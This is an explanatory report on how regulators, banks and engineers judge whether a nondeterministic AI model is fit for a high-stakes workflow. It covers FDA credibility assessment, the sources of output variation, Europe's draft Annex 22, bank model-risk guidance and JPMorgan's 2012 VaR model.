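# What counts as proof that a nondeterministic AI model is fit for a high-stakes workflow

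## What does it mean for a model to be fit for a task?

A general-purpose model is an AI model that its developer built for many tasks rather than for one in particular. Most are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on very large collections of text, first to predict the next piece of a passage and then to follow instructions. They can then summarise a contract or answer questions about a hospital record, although nobody trained them specifically for either job. Lenders, hospitals and criminal justice agencies would like to use such models. These organisations can deny someone a loan, delay a diagnosis or take away a person's liberty, so they normally want evidence that a new tool works before they rely on it.

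The evidence needed to show fitness is less clear for a general-purpose model than for older software, because the model has no single purpose to test it against. The model is also nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, partly because the software usually picks each word by a weighted random draw. "Proof" here can only mean enough evidence to make a decision, because a test covers only the cases in it and can't settle every case as a mathematical proof does. Tests of new drugs and newly qualified radiologists have the same limit, and institutions accept both while some doubt remains.

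Banking, medicine and forensic science have long had to decide how much doubt is too much. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. Their supervisors have looked for effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. In the United States, companies often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling software for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA grants permission for a stated use, based on evidence about that use. Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, bullets or DNA, and a judge decides whether a jury may hear the result. Scientific reviewers have pressed courts to ask for foundational validity, meaning evidence that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate at a known error rate.

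### How a model becomes one step in a workflow

Consider a hypothetical heart clinic that receives 1,000 referral letters a month from family doctors and wants a language model to pick out the urgent ones. Someone at the clinic must first write a prompt, a set of standing instructions that tells the model to read each letter, answer "urgent" or "routine", and copy out the sentence that decided the answer. Software then adds the letter and perhaps the clinic's referral criteria. It may also connect the model to tools, such as a search of the patient's recent blood tests. The model returns a few lines of text, which a nurse uses to decide whether to book the patient for this week or for the spring.

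The workflow is this whole sequence of steps, people, data and tools. Any part of it can spoil the result, even if the model hasn't changed. The prompt may leave out a warning sign that the clinic's doctors care about. The scanner may drop the second page, or the search may return the blood tests of another patient with the same name. The nurse may be too busy to open unflagged letters.

### Three claims that sound alike

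People who say "the model works" may be claiming general capability, task performance or workflow benefit. General capability means the model does well across many tasks, as scores on medical exams or programming tests might indicate. Task performance means that one configured system (a specific model version, prompt, set of documents and tools) does a particular task well, such as sorting one clinic's letters. Workflow benefit means the clinic gets better results with the system than without it.

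A model's general capability is only weak evidence of how well it will perform a particular task. Engineers who simulate medical devices call this problem applicability, meaning how relevant the tests are to the intended use. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulation that predicts how bone will remodel around the stem of a hip implant. Engineers may check it against strain measurements on a synthetic bone in a laboratory rig, but they want to use it for the whole range of anatomies, bone tissues and loads found in real patients. The closer the test conditions are to the conditions of use, the more a good result counts. The questions in a medical licensing exam are complete and tidily worded, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle a badly scanned letter. The clinic also doesn't strictly need a model with top scores,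 since a middling one may sort simple letters perfectly well.

Whether good performance on a task will improve the workflow is just as uncertain. Suppose nurses working alone catch 92 of every 100 urgent letters and the system alone catches 90. Together they might catch 98 if the nurses keep reading everything and the system picks up most of what they miss. They might catch only 90 if the nurses come to trust the flags and stop reading the other letters. Testing the system alone can't show which will happen. In its draft advice to drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), FDA therefore asks them to evaluate the human-AI team, not just the model, when a person is in the loop. To establish a benefit, an evaluator must still compare a team score of, say, 95 with the 92 the nurses catch alone, and count the hours they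 now spend on false alarms.

### The terms of testing

The clinic's letters supply an example for each of the terms that recur in all three fields.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The stated task, users, inputs and decisions for which people will rely on the model | Sorting the 1,000 typed letters a month that reach one heart clinic, where a nurse books patients on the result |
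| Verification | Checking that the builders implemented the system as they intended | The software sends 1,000 letters to the model and files 1,000 answers under the right patients |
| Validation | Gathering and judging evidence that the system does what the stated use requires | The clinic requires the system to catch at least 85% of urgent letters and tests it on 1,000 old ones |
| Reference standard | The answer that testers treat as correct | Three cardiologists read the 1,000 letters and, by majority, call 100 of them urgent |
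| Comparator | What testers measure the model against | The nurses who sort the letters now catch 92 of those 100 |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that the system catches | It flags 90 of the 100 urgent letters: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of other cases that the system rightly leaves alone | It leaves 810 of the 900 routine letters unflagged: 90% |
| Confidence interval | The range of true values that fit the test result reasonably well | Catching 90 of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 83% to 94% |

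Engineers do substantial work to verify a simulation. They run its code on problems whose exact solutions they already know, then estimate the numerical error that remains. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a set of slides by an FDA scientist (Pathmanathan, 2024), distinguishes verification, which checks whether the builders implemented the model correctly, from validation, which checks whether the model accurately represents the real world. A language model has no governing equation with a known solution to check it against. Verification can still catch a fault in the software around the model, such as the dropped page, but nearly all the evidence that the model is fit must come from validation.

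Two of these terms, "validation" and "comparator", have other meanings in other fields. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they choose between versions of a model, before the real test. The FDA calls that stage tuning and keeps the test data separate from it. In device simulation, "comparator" means the experimental data that engineers compare with the simulation's output, which is closer to the reference standard in the table. Viceconti and colleagues stress that validation is impossible without such data. The data can also be flawed. Three cardiologists may disagree, or agree and be wrong, so the FDA wants a summary of how well the reference method performs.

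Even with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, half of the system's flags are false, which the nurse will notice on the first day. The system flags 90 of the 100 urgent letters, but also 90 of the 900 routine ones. In a clinic where only 10 letters in 1,000 are urgent, the same system will flag 9 of those and 99 routine ones. About one flag in twelve is then correct, although sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Testers therefore also report the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, which is another result that depends on the context of use.

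The confidence interval also matters for the clinic's decision. The clinic requires a sensitivity of 85%, and the system caught 90 of the 100 urgent letters in the test, but a system with a true sensitivity of 83% could have scored that well by chance. Had the system caught 900 of 1,000 urgent letters, the interval would run from about 88% to 92% and clear the requirement. The FDA asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, and notes that repeatability studies, which put the same input through more than once, may help measure the uncertainty of a model's output. A confidence interval like the clinic's accounts only for sampling error, not for a faulty reference standard or for letters unlike those in the test.

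### Why the evidence must rise with influence and consequence

Testing could go on indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when to stop. The most developed rule for this comes from V&V 40, a standard for computer simulations of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The engineer first states a question of interest about the real world. In Pathmanathan's example, the question is whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial load that its makers anticipate. The engineer then defines the context of use, which covers what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence, such as physical fatigue tests, will be used alongside it.

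The engineer then rates the model risk, which combines model influence (how much the model's output contributes to the decision relative to the other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong). The higher the risk, the more demanding the tests must be. For bench testing, Pathmanathan describes three levels, from least to most demanding: a single sample, several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and a statistically relevant number.

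V&V 40 presents the two factors as the axes of a grid, but a rough product explains why they are the right two. The harm to expect from a model's mistakes is about

error rate × share of errors that reach the decision × harm per wrong decision.

If a nurse independently corrects half of a system's errors, a 10% error rate does as much harm as a 5% rate with nobody checking. Without the nurse, or if each error were deadlier, the error rate would have to be lower to keep the harm the same. It takes more test cases to show that a system meets a lower error rate.

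The FDA's 2025 draft applies these ideas to AI. It covers companies' use of AI models to produce information on the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It excludes drug discovery and office uses such as drafting a submission, so a clinic sorting letters would fall outside it. The aim is to establish a model's credibility, which the FDA defines as trust, based on collected evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use. In seven steps, the company defines the question of interest, defines the context of use, assesses the model risk, writes a plan for establishing credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

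The draft illustrates its risk rating with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now proposes using a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and sending those at low risk home. The model's prediction alone would decide who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

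In the other case, an AI system examines images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it holds the right volume. The FDA rates the consequence as high here too, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release, which lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium. The extra check doesn't change the consequence rating, because the FDA wants companies to judge how bad a wrong decision would be without regard to how they use the model.

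The vial case works because the sample measurement doesn't depend on what the AI system reported. Human review of a language model's output is often a weaker safeguard. A nurse who sees the word "routine" before opening the letter isn't judging it independently, and a clinic that rates the model's influence as low because of that review may be assuming that the review limits the influence when it should test whether it does. Even in the factory, a sample will probably reveal a filling machine that has drifted but may well miss one badly filled vial.

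A company need not discard a model that falls short at the last step. The FDA says the company can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the context of use. A system that fails when it alone decides which letters are urgent might pass, on the same test results, as a second check on letters that a nurse has already sorted.

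There are no final rules yet. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page updated in 2026, still describes the 2025 document as a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. (Under a 2026 executive order, the agency now writes "super intelligence" for AI, so newer documents may use either term (FDA, 2026).) The concepts behind the draft look more settled. ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, became final in January 2026. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the final guideline keeps the question of interest, the context of use, model influence and the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA is consulting on a separate approach for medical devices that use generative AI.

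Parts of the framework are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Only its first three steps draw on V&V 40, which engineers wrote for physics-based simulations, and Pathmanathan notes that the FDA's related guidance for devices excludes standalone data-driven models. The standard's reasoning about risk carries over to AI, but its testing methods do not. In the drug draft, the FDA also asks companies that build on a pre-trained model to specify the data behind it and explain how they kept the test data independent of the development data. A company that rents access to a commercial language model often cannot do either, because the developer has not published what the model was trained on. The company can partly solve this problem by testing the model on cases collected after the developer finished training it.

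Neither V&V 40 nor the draft gives a figure for how much evidence is enough. FDA's *Promoting Innovation in Medical Product Assessment* describes the standard as a high-level structure that does not set activities or criteria for particular kinds of model. The company and the regulator therefore have to judge how much evidence is enough, and the FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the test plan with it early. This lets the FDA examine what the company considers enough evidence before anyone knows the results.

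## Why does a model give different answers to the same input, and does that disqualify it?

A clinic that sends the same referral letter to its model twice may get "urgent" the first time and "routine" the second. The cause may be random sampling of words, rounding in the arithmetic, a new version of the model, or a change in the documents and tools that supply its input. The clinic can remove some of these but can only record others.

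### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If yᵢ is the score of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(yᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. Suppose that only "urgent" and "routine" are in play and that "urgent" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "urgent" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 0.1 it picks "routine" only about once in 22,000 runs. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

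A model can give different answers to the same input even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw and should, in theory, always give the same answer. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that a temperature of zero made ChatGPT's programs more alike from run to run but not identical, and described the reason as still controversial. Some models don't offer a temperature of zero. GPT-5 is one, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) measured its variation by running it three times on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

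The variation that remains at temperature zero starts with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models add long lists of numbers with this kind of rounding, often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three digits.

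Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel calculations on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. The company's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. They attribute the changes to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The server's software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for the size of the batch. With few requests, it may divide one long sum among several processor cores, while with many it may give each core a whole sum. The clinic's letter can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic when the server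 is busy than when it is quiet, although no other user's text enters the calculation. The matrix experiment makes batching the more convincing explanation for a single server. Across different machines, the type and number of GPUs also matter.

A tiny rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run on the same question. Each token affects the ones that follow, so the two texts can become very different. Reasoning models have more chances to diverge because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

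The model may also have changed. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion piece about good manufacturing practice (GMP, the rules for making medicines), Drapeau (2026) points out that customers who rent a model over the internet don't control it. The supplier can change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), standing instructions or safety filters, and customers may not be able to see the change.

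A model may also answer differently because its tools or documents give it new information. If the clinic's software looks up recent blood tests and a new result arrives between two runs, the model's full input changes even though the letter is the same, so a different answer may be correct. The clinic can tell whether this happened only if it saved the search results from each run.

Rewording the input can also change a model's answer, which is a separate problem from nondeterminism. One family doctor writes "chest tightness on exertion" and another "tight chest when climbing stairs". A deterministic model will always give the same answer to the same letter, but it may still call the first letter urgent and the second routine. Running each letter ten times won't reveal this, so testers have to reword the letters without changing their meaning and see whether the answers change.

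### How much supposedly deterministic models vary

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the same inputs and settings and a temperature of zero. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs. Consistency varied widely by task, with GPT-4o choosing the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of puzzles about the order of three objects but for only half of the college mathematics questions.

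The wording varied more than the answers. On one set of questions, about humorous edits to film and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 95% of the questions, but its ten responses to a question were never all identical. The difference in wording wouldn't bother a nurse, but it might break a program that requires the word "urgent" in a fixed place.

Longer outputs were also less stable, which favours the clinic's short format of one word and a copied sentence. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but one further result is still relevant. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest Llama model on their own GPUs, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its outputs were deterministic, which fits the later explanation that batching causes the variation.

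Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That is about three questions, since the competition has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the two figures fell to zero and 0.12. Because 32-bit numbers need twice the memory, the team also wrote software that stores the model in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32.

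Thinking Machines eliminated the variation on a single server. Its engineers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the server's basic operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out the same.

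The deterministic server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, or 42 after the engineers improved one component, compared with 26 on the ordinary server. The engineers had not yet put much effort into optimising it. The delay would hardly matter to a clinic with 1,000 letters a month, though it might to a company that answers millions of customers.

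Commercial models still give varying answers at a temperature of zero. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compared repeated runs at this setting and measured an exact-match rate of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, treats this setting as near-deterministic, on the grounds that the remaining variation affects only the few items where two options are almost tied. How many items are affected depends on the task, as GPT-4o's mathematics answers showed.

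Engineers are also looking for remedies with less overhead. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that narrows the differences between numerical formats and adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches, but does not guarantee identical outputs. It also cites LLM-42, a method for deterministic serving. For now, an organisation that needs exactly repeatable outputs can get them by running an open model on its own machines, while a customer of a commercial service depends on what the supplier offers.

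### Two models that are both 99% accurate

Suppose the clinic can choose between two models, each of which sorts 1,000 letters with 99% accuracy. Each time the first model runs, it has a 1% chance of getting any given letter wrong. The second always gets the same 10 letters wrong and the other 990 right. The table shows the average number of errors left under several procedures, assuming nurses make no mistakes on the letters they decide.

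| Procedure | First model: fails at random | Second model: fails on the same letters |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10 | 10 |
| Two runs, and a nurse decides any letter on which they disagree | 0.1 | 10 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 0.3 | 10 |
| Majority vote of five runs | 0.01 | 10 |
| One run, and a reviewer who catches half of all errors | 5 | 5 |
| One run, and a nurse decides the 10 letters the second model gets wrong | 9.9 | 0 |

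Running the first model twice exposes nearly all of its errors. The two runs will differ on about 20 letters (1,000 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99), which a nurse can read in an hour or so. Both runs will be wrong on only one letter in 10,000. The second model gives the same answer every time, so it would get a perfect score on a test of repeatability alone.

Voting works for the same reason. The majority of three runs is wrong only if at least two of the runs are wrong, and for the first model the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With the second model, the clinic would pay for three runs and get the same ten errors, and those ten patients would lose out no matter how many times their doctors sent the letters again.

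The errors a human reviewer would catch are harder to predict. The table assumes that a reviewer spots both kinds of error equally well, which is unlikely. Random errors can fall on any letter, including one that plainly describes a heart attack, and a nurse who reads that letter will see the mistake. Recurring errors often have a common cause, and each may look reasonable by itself.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a real case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, meaning departures from its manufacturing rules, and its quality team approved every rating. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they noticed that one site had never had a high one, a pattern nobody could have seen by reviewing ratings one at a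 time. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool rated the risk low or medium, and some of those ratings should have been high.

The second model is easier to fix once someone finds the pattern in its errors. If all ten errors are on letters that use one hospital's template, the clinic can send those letters straight to a nurse. No such rule would help with the first model, because its errors aren't concentrated in one kind of letter.

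Real models answer some questions consistently and others inconsistently. In the college mathematics test, GPT-4o was right in all ten runs on 44% of the questions, wrong in all ten on 12%, and right in only some runs on the other 44%. Voting, or taking the majority answer from several runs, helps only where the model is right more than half the time. If it is right about a letter in 40% of its runs, the majority answer from three runs will be right only 35% of the time. The clinic should therefore run each of its test letters several times before deciding whether voting is worth the money.

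### Should an organisation insist on determinism?

The best argument for determinism is that it makes disputed decisions easier to investigate. Suppose the model calls a patient's letter routine, the patient has a heart attack, and the family asks why the model made that call. With a deterministic system, an investigator can run the letter again, get the same answer, then delete the line about the patient's age and see whether the answer changes. If the system is nondeterministic, a changed answer might be due to chance, and the investigator has to run each version many times to find out. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* also gives exact replay and audit trails as reasons to care about identical outputs.

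Deterministic systems are also easier to test after a change. Engineers rerun a set of old cases whenever they alter the software, which they call regression testing. With a deterministic system, any changed answer must come from the alteration. The first model in the example would give different answers on about 20 letters in 1,000 even without a change, so its engineers would have to compare error rates, which takes more cases. Atil and colleagues make a similar point about unit tests, which check one small function at a time against an expected result.

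Both advantages are real, but a good log provides part of the first. If the clinic stores the letter, the retrieved documents, the model version and the output, it can prove what the model told the nurse without rerunning the model. Replay can also fail. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time a case reaches court. Replay can work at temperatures above zero, because software generates its "random" draws from a starting number called a seed. A server with reproducible arithmetic can repeat those draws exactly if someone has saved the seed.

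The second model is the obvious objection to requiring determinism, because it would pass and still be wrong about the same patients every time. A fixed answer can also hide uncertainty. If "urgent" has a probability of 51% and "routine" 49%, greedy decoding on a deterministic server returns "urgent" every time, and the nurse can't tell that the two were almost equally likely. Ten random draws would show this. Yuan and colleagues also favour repeated random sampling, but their reason is that the score from a single run can depend on the hardware and the batch size. They advise researchers who can run the test several times to report the average with error bars, and those who can run it only once to use greedy decoding in 32-bit arithmetic.

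Drapeau adds that drug companies already validate methods that vary, such as tests of a medicine's potency on living cells, and that their employees vary more than these methods do. Courts hear testimony from forensic examiners who do not always repeat their own conclusions, and they admit results from DNA software that uses random sampling. In each case somebody can measure the variation and set a limit on it. For language models, Drapeau thinks the harder problem is that variation comes together with training data the customer can't inspect and changes the customer may not be told about, neither of which deterministic output would fix.

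Determinism is therefore worth the trade-offs where people will need to reproduce individual decisions, but it is a poor substitute for measuring errors. A designer can also make only the step that needs it deterministic. For example, a medical device can use a language model to talk to patients and fixed rules to set the dose.

### Europe's draft rule for medicine factories

European regulators have proposed allowing only deterministic AI models, which give identical outputs for identical inputs, in critical applications in medicines manufacturing. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published the proposal for consultation in July 2025 as *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. It worked on the text with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft defines critical applications as those with a direct impact on patient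 safety, product quality or data integrity. Models used in them must also be static, meaning they do not keep learning during use. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications by name, but factories may use them for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft's ban on language models doesn't quite follow from its two conditions, although the draft presents it as a consequence of them. A frozen open model on a server like the one Thinking Machines built would be static and give the same output for the same input, but the draft would still exclude it.

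The conditions also allow the second model from the example, but the draft's other requirements might catch its errors. PIC/S wants test data that cover rare variations and every relevant subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and the factory must keep monitoring it in use. A tester could apply all of these requirements to a nondeterministic model by running each case several times.

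Other clauses would be harder for a language model to meet, even if the regulators dropped the determinism requirement. The draft calls for a record of which input features led to each decision, and for a confidence score that lets the system mark a doubtful case "undecided". Drapeau objects that a language model's explanation is only more output and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Drapeau also objects that a high token probability doesn't mean the statement is true. Both objections also apply to a deterministic language model.

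The ban may be dropped. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), and industry associations asked the agency to allow language models in critical uses under a risk-based framework. O'Connell (2026) interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. Cuddy said the drafters were considering judging a model by its impact on patients and products, and by how well a factory can reduce the risks, instead of by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. That would bring the annex closer to the FDA's approach of rating influence and consequence.

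EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, which announced the workshop, lists questions for experts, including how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models and what evidence would show that guardrails (automatic checks on a model's output) are reliable. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

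The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA first expected to finish it by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date.

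## How do banks decide that a model may be used?

US bank supervisors have published guidance on models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin on credit scoring. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader joint guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the Fed's document number. It covers model risk, the danger that a bank will make a bad decision because a model is wrong or because someone uses it for a job it doesn't suit. The 2008 financial crisis had supplied many examples. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, recalls that banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and that nobody independent had challenged those models enough.

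On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps most of the older ideas but is less strict about how banks carry them out. It doesn't cover generative AI, so a bank that wants to use a language model has to work out for itself how much of the mature method for approving other models applies.

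### Validating a credit model

Suppose a bank wants to use a statistical model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. SR 26-2 keeps three components of validation from 2011: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To judge conceptual soundness, a validator examines how the developers designed the model and why they expected the design to work. The validator asks why they chose the inputs and whether the borrowers in the data resemble the people who will apply. If the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment, the data include little from a recession. The data also leave out applicants the bank turned down, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The validator may accept both weaknesses, but has to record them and consider whether they limit how the bank can use the model.

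Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. The developers might build the model on loans from 2019 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023, which bankers call out-of-time testing. Suppose the model estimated a 2% chance of default for each of 5,000 borrowers in 2023. The bank would expect about 100 defaults, and if borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance would typically move the total by about 10 (the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). A total of 150 is far outside that range. Borrowers aren't quite independent, since one factory closure can cause many defaults, so the validator would look for a common cause before concluding that the model is at fault. If the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, the developers may only need to scale its estimates up. If it no longer separates borrowers who default from those who repay, they will probably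 have to rebuild it.

Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks after approval and looks for changes in the bank's business. A prediction that a borrower will default within a year can take a year to check, so the bank also watches for earlier signs of problems. If self-employed people rise from 5% of applicants to 20%, the bank is using the model on a population that its developers barely tested it on, and the bank can detect this in a month.

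### How much validation a model needs

SR 26-2 ties the rigour of all this work to materiality. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions rest on its output. A model that prices a $5 billion mortgage portfolio has high exposure, and one that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement has an important purpose even if the portfolio is small. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions. The bank may only have to list an immaterial model, monitor it and notice if it becomes more important.

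The reasoning is close to the FDA's rating of influence and consequence. Banks also have to consider aggregate risk, which matters a great deal for language models. If a bank uses one supplier's model to read loan files, answer customers and summarise fraud alerts, a single flaw could affect all three uses, although each might look minor when a validator rates it alone.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. The agencies allow exceptions, for example when the business need is urgent, if the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them and sets suitable controls. A bank whose credit model has stopped working in a sudden recession might use an unvalidated replacement for loans under $5,000 and have an underwriter read every approval. The exception is sensible because the old model could do more damage than the new one. But the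 agencies set no deadline for finishing the validation, so a bank has to set its own or it may use a temporary model for years.

Banks must also deal with models they can't open. Many buy credit scores or whole models from suppliers who keep the code and data secret. SR 26-2 still treats validation as an important part of managing such products, whether the bank does it or pays an outside party. The validator should try to understand the design, the development data and the performance, and should keep comparing outputs with outcomes. Much of this is possible without the code. The bank can run 20,000 of its own old loans through a purchased credit model and count the defaults in each band. It can't do much about conceptual soundness if the supplier won't describe the data, and the agencies don't say how much good outcomes analysis can make up for that. Their separate guidance on suppliers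 is also changing. In November 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), the agencies gave the public more time to comment on a new proposal. (Suppliers also update their models, which a later section covers.)

### Who can challenge a model

Validation helps only if someone can act on a bad result, so supervisors ask for "effective challenge". In 2011 they said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator with good incentives doesn't earn a bonus when the model goes live, a competent one can follow the mathematics, and an influential one can make the developers change the model.

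The 2026 text, SR 26-2, asks for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to bring about changes. Expertise and standing are nearly the same as the competence and influence in SR 11-7, but independence replaces incentives, and the agencies say less about it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that SR 11-7 went into detail on separate reporting lines, pay and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous and effective the review is than on how the bank organises its risk department.

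A good argument for the change is that a small bank may have only one person who understands its credit model, and moving that person to another department doesn't improve the review. Orrick also reports that the industry found supervisors applying the old guidance more rigidly than they had intended, especially to small banks. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under the old guidance. The argument against the change is that outsiders can check an organisation chart far more easily than rigour. A bank can sincerely believe that its review was rigorous even when the reviewers were anxious not to delay a colleague's project. A later section considers whether in-house validators can be independent enough.

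The agencies have also reduced the pressure to comply with SR 26-2. Departing from it will not by itself draw supervisory criticism, the formal findings that examiners expect a bank to fix. Under a footnote, the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. An examiner can therefore object if a bank's credit model is causing dangerous losses, but not merely because nobody wrote a validation report.

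### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, a separate validation team at JPMorgan Chase approved a model that reported about half as much risk as the one it replaced. The bank's own task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened and reported in January and March 2013, respectively.

The model calculated value at risk (VaR) for the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office's traders in London held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. If the one-day VaR is $100 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only about one trading day in twenty. By mid-January, the rise in the office's VaR had pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Management raised the limit temporarily while the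 office waited for a new model, which its staff thought would correct an overestimate. According to the Senate subcommittee, the new model cut the office's VaR for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million.

The task force found that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data between them by hand. The validators had called this process error-prone but approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate it. Nobody checked whether it did. The validators also required only limited back-testing, which compares past VaR figures with actual daily losses, and didn't analyse the results well enough. The office had pressed them to hurry, and the task force thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

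One flaw was in the formula for how much a price had moved. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new prices, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, the result should have been 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that the mistake probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, though it couldn't say how much the VaR fell.

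In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The newer model gave the traders more room under the limit while they enlarged their bets, but it didn't cause the bets to fail. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter, according to the subcommittee.

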